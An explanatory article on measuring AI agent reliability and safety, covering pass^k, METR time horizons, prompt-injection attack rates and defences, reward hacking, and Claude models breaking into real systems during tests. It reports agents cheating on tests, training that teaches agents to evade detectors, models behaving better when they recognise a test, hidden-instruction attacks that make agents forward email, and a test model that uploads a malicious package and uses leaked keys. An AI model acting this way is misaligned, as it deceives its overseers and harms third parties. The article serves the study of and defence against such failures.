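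Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, all since superseded. They used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with an AI model writing 100,000 requests for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among up to 90,000, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, and overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

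The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding a shutdown, where the researchers varied the system prompt. Its forecast probabilities were off by an average of five percentage points. None of the experiments extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude. A forecast from a test of 1,000 requests to a service that handles billions would extend the line over at least six, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over that range.

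### What neither method can detect

Both methods assume that future requests will resemble past ones. If a company gives its chatbot access to users' bank accounts, no earlier conversation can show how the chatbot will handle them. Attackers also change their requests when the old ones stop working, and Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against such changes.

Replay also cannot detect harm that builds up between a user and the new model, because the new model writes only one reply, after a conversation that the old model helped to shape. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But their graders labelled only the final reply, so they could miss failures that develop gradually.

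The forecast will also miss any failure that the grader can't recognise, and comparing the forecast with production results won't reveal the omission. If a grader misses 80% of lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is five times higher. OpenAI's graders for deception read the model's chain of thought, so they depend on the model reasoning openly about what it is doing. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning.

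## AI agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

Replaying an old conversation produces one new reply, which shows only what a model did once. Anyone who gives work to an AI agent also needs to know whether it would do the same thing again. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five runs and refuses it in the other two, although the request and policy are the same every time.

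Runs can differ even at temperature zero, because a server may round its calculations slightly differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. One changed word early in a task can lead an agent to open a different file, after which the two runs may have little in common.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs of the same task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. Pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models, where a programmer can generate ten programs and keep whichever one works. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents, which get only one run with each customer.

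Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A always fails the same 20% of its tasks and always completes the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every run of every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@8 | 80% | 99.9997% |
| Pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

Agent A is much easier to repair. It fails the same tasks every time, so an engineer can look for what those tasks have in common, and one rerun of a task shows whether a change has fixed it. In the meantime, the company can give those tasks to people. Agent B's failures have no common feature, and an engineer needs 14 successful reruns in a row to be reasonably sure that a repair has worked.

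Agent B's failures are easier to work around, though, if a program can check each result and failed attempts do no harm. Allowing three attempts per task would raise Agent B's success rate to 99.2% but would not help Agent A. Retrying is suitable for code that has to pass a set of tests, but not for refunds, because a failed attempt could pay the wrong person.

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it n times, count the c successes and calculate

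pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would manage eight in a row 17% of the time. The formula is accurate only on average. Nine successes in ten would have given an estimate of 20%, and seven would have given zero. It needs many tasks, or many more than k runs of each.

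Real agents fall between A and B. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 19.3% of individual runs and 13.8% of sequences of five runs. If every task had a 19.3% chance of success, agents would pass five times in a row in only about one in 3,700 sequences, so most of the successes must have come from tasks the agents could do dependably. But of 24 tasks with at least one pass, only 12 passed every time. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Sol to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Repeating the tasks barely changed any model's average score, because the tasks that went worse the second time cancelled out those that went better.

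The same agent can also be steady on one kind of task and erratic on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, ran each task three times. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 (the share of tasks it passed all three times) equalled its pass@3 (the share it passed at least once), so it either passed a given task every time or failed it every time. Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on "go" tasks. On "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. The paper concludes that these failures recur, but a pass^3 of zero is weak evidence of that, because an agent with a 30% chance of success on each run would succeed three times in a row on only 2.7% of tasks.

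Developers can test whether a new release is more consistent than the previous one by comparing them task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. If a new release gains 20 consistently solved tasks and loses 8, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

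### Errors that build up over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step independently has a probability p of ruining the task, the agent's chance of completing n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula given earlier for completing a series of tasks.

| Steps | 1% risk per step | 0.1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
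| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

By this arithmetic, each extra nine in Karpathy's "march of nines" lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

The independence assumption leaves out, among other things, an agent's ability to recover from a mistake, for example by running its code, reading the error message and correcting the line. If 1% of steps contain a mistake, catching nine in ten before they do damage raises the agent's success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Teaching an agent to notice its mistakes may therefore help as much as teaching it to make fewer.

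Mistakes also cluster, as a chatbot's false claims do. An agent that misreads a travel date may book the wrong flight, hotel and car, but these mistakes cause only one task to fail.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has no risk of failure on half of its tasks and a 2% risk per step on the other half, for an average of 1% per step. Its overall success rate over 100 steps is then 57%, and all the failures are in the harder half. A developer who used the average rate would predict 37% and would not know which tasks to work on.

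### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, presented their study at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether identical runs give the same result | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the task's success rate |
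| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, new data formats and reworded requests | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − probability of a violation × average severity |

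Agent A has an outcome consistency of 1, because p is always 1 or 0. Agent B's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the metric means little without the success rate. Using few runs per task inflates the measured score. With five runs per task, Agent B would succeed all five times on some tasks by luck and look perfectly consistent on them, and its average measured score would be about 0.49.

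The consistency dimension also includes whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run. The resource score falls as the standard deviation of use across runs grows relative to the average. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the runs where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination means that an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Agent B could be perfectly calibrated by claiming 80% confidence on every run, but this would not help a user decide which results to check. Its predictability score would be 0.84, only slightly better than the 0.80 of an equally successful agent that always claims to be certain.

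The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent after it finished how confident it was.

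Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only a little, much less than accuracy did. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. It was also uneven across the dimensions:

- Consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.
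- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Many still did worse when someone reworded the request, though the newest models were modestly better at this.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.
- Rule violations became much rarer. The most common were financial, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

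The researchers suspect that developers have been training for calibration and safety, but can't confirm this from outside.

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and the 26 tasks in τ-bench are very few. If consistency scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error on a τ-bench average would be about 0.15, enough to hide a modest improvement. The researchers used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) for each benchmark, and they used a language model to judge violations. They also set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

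Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Some people object that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, since an agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it.

The objection is stronger than that reply suggests, because consistency has to rise well before accuracy is perfect. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. On a fixed set of tasks, then, agents do eventually become consistent as they become more capable. The question remains open because the tasks change. The researchers point out that their field keeps designing harder benchmarks. Users also give better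 agents harder work.

How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone checks its work. The researchers say an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews everything it does, but unacceptable when it works alone.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, which is usually several times longer than the agent does. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR would expect it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times in five. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The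 agent attempts each one six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both horizons come from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets.

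| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the years. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed, but the confidence intervals are far too wide to establish that capability grew faster than reliability.

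If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). The actual ratio is a sixth for Opus 4.5 and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. These agents fail at many short tasks and complete some long ones, so length is only one of the things that make a task hard for them.

A 50% horizon also combines failures that occur on every run with failures that occur only on some. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore partly resembled both Agent A and Agent B.

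Many employers would want a 99% horizon. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 that far gives a horizon of about 46 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. To measure one, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give another reason to distrust the short end of the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are only a little harder for AI models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also call the assumption that all runs are independent "certainly wrong", and their own model allows for correlation between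 repeated runs.

METR has too few hard tasks to measure long horizons well. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which makes the model's upper limit difficult to find. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy", the newsletter Understanding AI reported. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that its suite can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

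The choice of tasks affects every estimate. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5, although neither model had changed.

### How to score a run in which the agent cheated

Some agents pass METR's tests by cheating, which METR (2026) defined in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Training can encourage cheating if it rewards a pass however the agent obtained it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup, and the measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs that involved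 cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a user, who asked for working software and didn't get it. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes may overestimate it. Leaving them out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and with an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

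The measured horizon can therefore change between releases even if only the rate of cheating has changed. Under METR's usual rule, a new model that is no more skilled than the old one, but cheats less on tasks it could already solve, will appear to have a longer horizon. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

### Success rates on real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, which real work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on its own researchers' use of coding agents, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success on the shorter tasks doubled, but failures fell only from 77% to 54%, a reduction of 30%. The success rate varied by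 type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about what these figures imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates an 80% horizon on real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart at four hours. Extrapolating METR's trend to newer models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

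Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which differences in the tasks and scoring might explain. The comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons, because METR had not measured the newer models. Still, a company deciding how much work to hand over without review would do better to use success rates from its own tasks than a horizon based on METR's tasks.

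METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where a task needed judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

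On tasks like these, the grader's inconsistency gets mixed up with the agent's. If an agent succeeded every time, but the grader wrongly failed one run in ten at random, the agent's measured pass^8 would be only 43%.

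## Prompt injection, where attackers respond to each fix

In a prompt injection, an attacker deliberately causes an agent to fail by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel has hidden a line on its page asking AI assistants to recommend it. The user never sees the line, but the agent may follow it as though the user had written it.

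*Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, a November 2025 post from Anthropic, describes a more harmful case than a biased hotel recommendation. An agent drafting replies to a user's emails reads one with hidden instructions and forwards confidential messages to a stranger.

A developer can estimate how often users will encounter most other failures by sampling the usage distribution, but attackers look for inputs that work. Suppose an agent has five weaknesses, and 90% of successful attacks use the same one. The developer fixes it, replays last month's attacks and finds 90% fewer successes. If attackers then switch to the other four weaknesses, their actual success rate may return to its earlier level. Accidental faults, such as a broken tool, don't shift to other weaknesses after a fix, so an agent's robustness to them is a poor guide to its resistance to attack.

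### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

Researchers therefore measure an attack success rate, which describes how an agent does against a stated attacker instead of in ordinary use. They report it in three ways:

- per attempt, the share of all attempts that succeed;
- per scenario, the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds;
- within k attempts, the probability that an attacker who tries k times succeeds at least once.

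The rate at which attackers succeed within k attempts is pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass. If attempts were independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt would give a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This is the same calculation as for a chatbot's false claims.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how that model, released in November 2025, performed on a test by the security company Gray Swan.

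| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some scenarios are easy to attack and others take many attempts to break. Calculating the rate over many attempts from the rate for one can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

The most useful measure depends on the attacker. An attacker who plants an instruction on a popular web page gets one attempt at every agent that reads it. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, 100,000 visits would give the attacker control of about 500 agents. An attacker who wants one company's files, and can keep sending emails, cares about the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

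### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports prompt injection tests for coding, computer use (where the agent operates a graphical interface) and browsing. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error, made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, people paid to find weaknesses, with 10 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned before acting.

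| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards in the first two tests were probes, which scan whatever the agent reads for likely injections. The browser test added a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it.

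Within each row, the two models faced the same scenarios and number of attempts, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Opus 5 was clearly harder to attack. However, the coding result may overstate its resistance, because Shade had trained on an earlier set of models before Anthropic tested the new ones with it. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

The number of scenarios also limits what the percentages can show. Opus 5's 0.54% rate in computer use is about 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. With a different scenario in its place, the overall rate could have been zero or several times higher. In the browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios. That bound applies only to attacks like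 the ones in the test.

Newer or more capable models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 but 29.7% of the time against the more capable Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 seems to have kept Opus 5's gains, as Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the model reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 came close to Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

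### Comparing one year's test with the next

Anthropic's browser figures from 2025 and 2026 come from different tests. In the November 2025 test, the attacker combined techniques already known to work and made 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1% against its new browser extension, which ran Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. The success rate against later models was zero even without safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test and adopted stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

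Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on the new test, attacks against the old model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. Those safeguards stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on this test.

Anthropic reran Opus 4.5 under the new test conditions, which made a direct comparison possible. On the same harder test and without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 3.8%, a reduction of 78%. Comparing the 1% from November 2025 with Opus 5's 3.7%, which Anthropic measured without safeguards, would wrongly suggest that resistance had got worse. Anthropic had also replaced its grader because the old one was no longer available, and the new one produces fewer false alarms.

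Coding and computer use have the same problem. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test published in February 2026, VentureBeat reported, while the later Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of attempts in the July test. A stronger attacker is the most likely explanation, but the two results aren't enough to confirm it. In computer use, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic may have kept the same scenarios until July, though the attacker could still have changed.

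### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published less. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, it gave a single score for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, against known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to outside services. That score can't show how a browser agent would do against an attacker who adapts.

Figures for successive OpenAI models come from a competitor, Anthropic. It ran 1,130 attacks from a public competition on its own models and others, across 28 scenarios that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers.

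| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The failure rate of OpenAI's models barely changed between releases, while that of Anthropic's fell by almost two-thirds. Anthropic, which ran the tests, has an obvious interest in this result. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards and OpenAI's through the public service, which may have them, and that difference would favour OpenAI. The attacks were a fixed set, so no model faced an attacker who learned from its replies.

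### Finding attacks and retraining

Both companies use a version of Tesla's loop for driving mistakes, but they produce many of the failures themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how it protects the agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI trains an AI attacker that learns from its successes and failures. It then retrains the agent against the best attacker it has, giving priority to "the attacks where the target agents currently fail", as ITPro quotes the company. OpenAI aims to find and fix weaknesses before criminals use them.

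Anthropic keeps a library of attacks found by its own automated attackers, by outside testers and by monitoring real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and their safeguards.

Neither company claims that this will end prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI compared it to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but expected a fast enough loop to keep reducing the real-world risk. In November 2025 Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly writes in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing it is impossible in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better.

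In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested published defences whose designers had reported low attack success rates. Attackers who could adapt to each defence defeated most of them. A low rate against fixed attacks may show only that nobody has yet tried to get around the defence. Anthropic cites this work as a reason to test with adaptive attackers.

Those tests can also be harsher than real conditions. An attacker in Anthropic's tests can practise on the scenario and try hundreds of times, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt raises the risk of detection. The published rates therefore don't predict how many users will be attacked, which also depends on how many attackers try.

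Retraining a model on more successful attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities, who ran two attack tools against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained one copy on each tool's successes. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks they had chosen because they were easy to break. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11.

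The researchers think that the larger collection mostly repeated a few techniques in different wording. If so, a developer who counts attacks instead of techniques would overestimate how much the training covers. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 19 to 11 about one time in fifteen, and the same pattern appeared in only three of the study's four set-ups.

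The same researchers built a system, PIPETTE, that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their instructions about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

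A developer can also restrict what the agent can do, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. According to Anthropic, injections are especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and take actions for the user. Removing either ability prevents the worst outcomes, even if the agent doesn't recognise the attack. For example, Fortune reported that Atlas has a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. Companies that use Claude in Chrome can restrict it to approved websites.

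An attacker can't overcome a fixed limit with better wording. Suppose an agent can make payments, and an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. The table shows the largest average loss per attack at two spending limits, both at that success rate and if attackers find a method that works 10% of the time.

| Spending limit | Attack succeeds 0.1% of the time | Attack succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
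| $10,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| $50 | $0.05 | $5 |

Retraining might bring the 10% back down until attackers find another method. The $50 limit caps the loss from any single payment, however good the attackers become, but it also means the agent can't book a $400 flight without asking. An agent without the user's passwords can't answer the user's emails, and one restricted to ten websites can't search for the best price.

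Asking the user to approve each action keeps more of the agent's abilities but takes up the user's time. A user who has approved 500 harmless requests may well approve the harmful one without reading it. Atlas's "Watch Mode" keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites, but the user has to be there, so the agent saves them less work. Anthropic originally required the user to approve every action in Chrome and now lets a classifier do so by default. The classifier can stop a hijacked agent, but it is a learned system too, so attackers can look for actions that it wrongly approves.

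A well-designed defense can preserve far more of an agent's usefulness than a crude filter. After PIPETTE's training, the Qwen model completed 63 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) before. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Help Net Security reported that under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

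Better resistance is also the only defence against some attacks. Restricting access to passwords and payments wouldn't stop the hotel's hidden line, because the harm is in the recommendation itself, and an agent that can't influence its user's decisions is of little use. Fixed limits are better suited to harm that is severe and easy to define in advance, such as large payments, deleted files or messages to strangers. They also restrain agents that exceed their permissions when no attacker is involved.

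## Reward hacking and unauthorised actions by AI agents

An agent can exceed its permissions without an attacker's involvement if training has rewarded it for doing so. Developers train agents by setting them tasks and reinforcing behaviour that earns a high score, so a forbidden shortcut that scores well becomes more likely to be repeated. Retraining the agent to stop may teach it to escape detection instead.

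### Passing the test without fixing the program

Suppose a shop's program should add 20% tax to every price but leaves prices unchanged, and a test checks that $50 becomes $60. A coding agent told to make the test pass could correct the calculation. It could also change the test to expect $50, or add a line that returns $60 whenever the price is $50. If the reward depends only on whether the test passes, all three changes receive the same reward. Changing the test and adding the special line are reward hacking, since the agent gets the reward without doing the work the developer wanted to measure.

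Cheating can spread quickly during training even if the agent rarely tries it at first. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, cheating always succeeds, and the agent cheats in 1% of attempts, then cheating accounts for 2.5% of the successes. If training simply made each round of attempts resemble the last round's successes, the agent would be cheating in about half of its attempts after five rounds. On harder tasks, where honest attempts succeed only 4% of the time, it would be cheating in more than 80% of attempts after two rounds. Real training is less crude, but it also tends to favour cheating most on the tasks that are hardest to do honestly.

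The direct remedy is to change what earns the reward. Developers can restore the original test before scoring, so that an agent gains nothing by altering it, and can check other prices, so that a special line for $50 is not enough to pass. But they have to find each shortcut first. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported cheating in all of its tests of models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

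### When a detector becomes part of the training

A developer who can't block every shortcut may train with a detector, such as a second model that reads the agent's work, and penalise any run it flags. Without false alarms, the measured rate of cheating is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheating the detector catches.

| | True rate | Share caught | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 9% |
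| After, if the agent cheats less | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| After, if the agent mostly cheats less visibly | 9% | 10% | 0.9% |

The penalty makes flagged runs rarer, and either change in the agent would have that effect. The measured rate falls by 90% in both cases, so it can't show which change occurred.

A reader could tell whether the agent cheats less or just cheats less visibly by checking a random sample of the runs that the detector passed. Only about one in 1,000 of those runs would contain cheating if the agent cheats less, compared with about one in 12 if its cheating has become less visible. In the second case, a reader who checks 100 runs should find cheating in around eight. This works only if the reader can recognise cheating that the detector missed.

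Checking with a second detector that the developer never uses in training takes less work. If this detector catches 60% of cheating throughout, the rate it measures would fall from 6% to 0.6% in the first case but only to 5.4% in the second. It should rely on different evidence from the first detector, such as which files changed instead of what the agent wrote about them, or the agent may learn to evade both during training.

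Developers can also set tasks that have no honest solution, so that any success must involve cheating. OpenAI similarly tested models on questions about charts after removing the images. The weakness of this method is evaluation awareness, since an agent that recognises an impossible task as a test may behave better than it does in real use.

### Claude's attacks on real systems

Anthropic has identified four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

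In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked passwords or keys, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. That rate means very little because 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. It would be more useful to divide by the number of runs in which the model could have attacked a real system and had some reason to, but nobody has counted those runs.

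At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. To test this, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

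In another run, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When that run was restarted, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the first outcome alone gave misleading reassurance.

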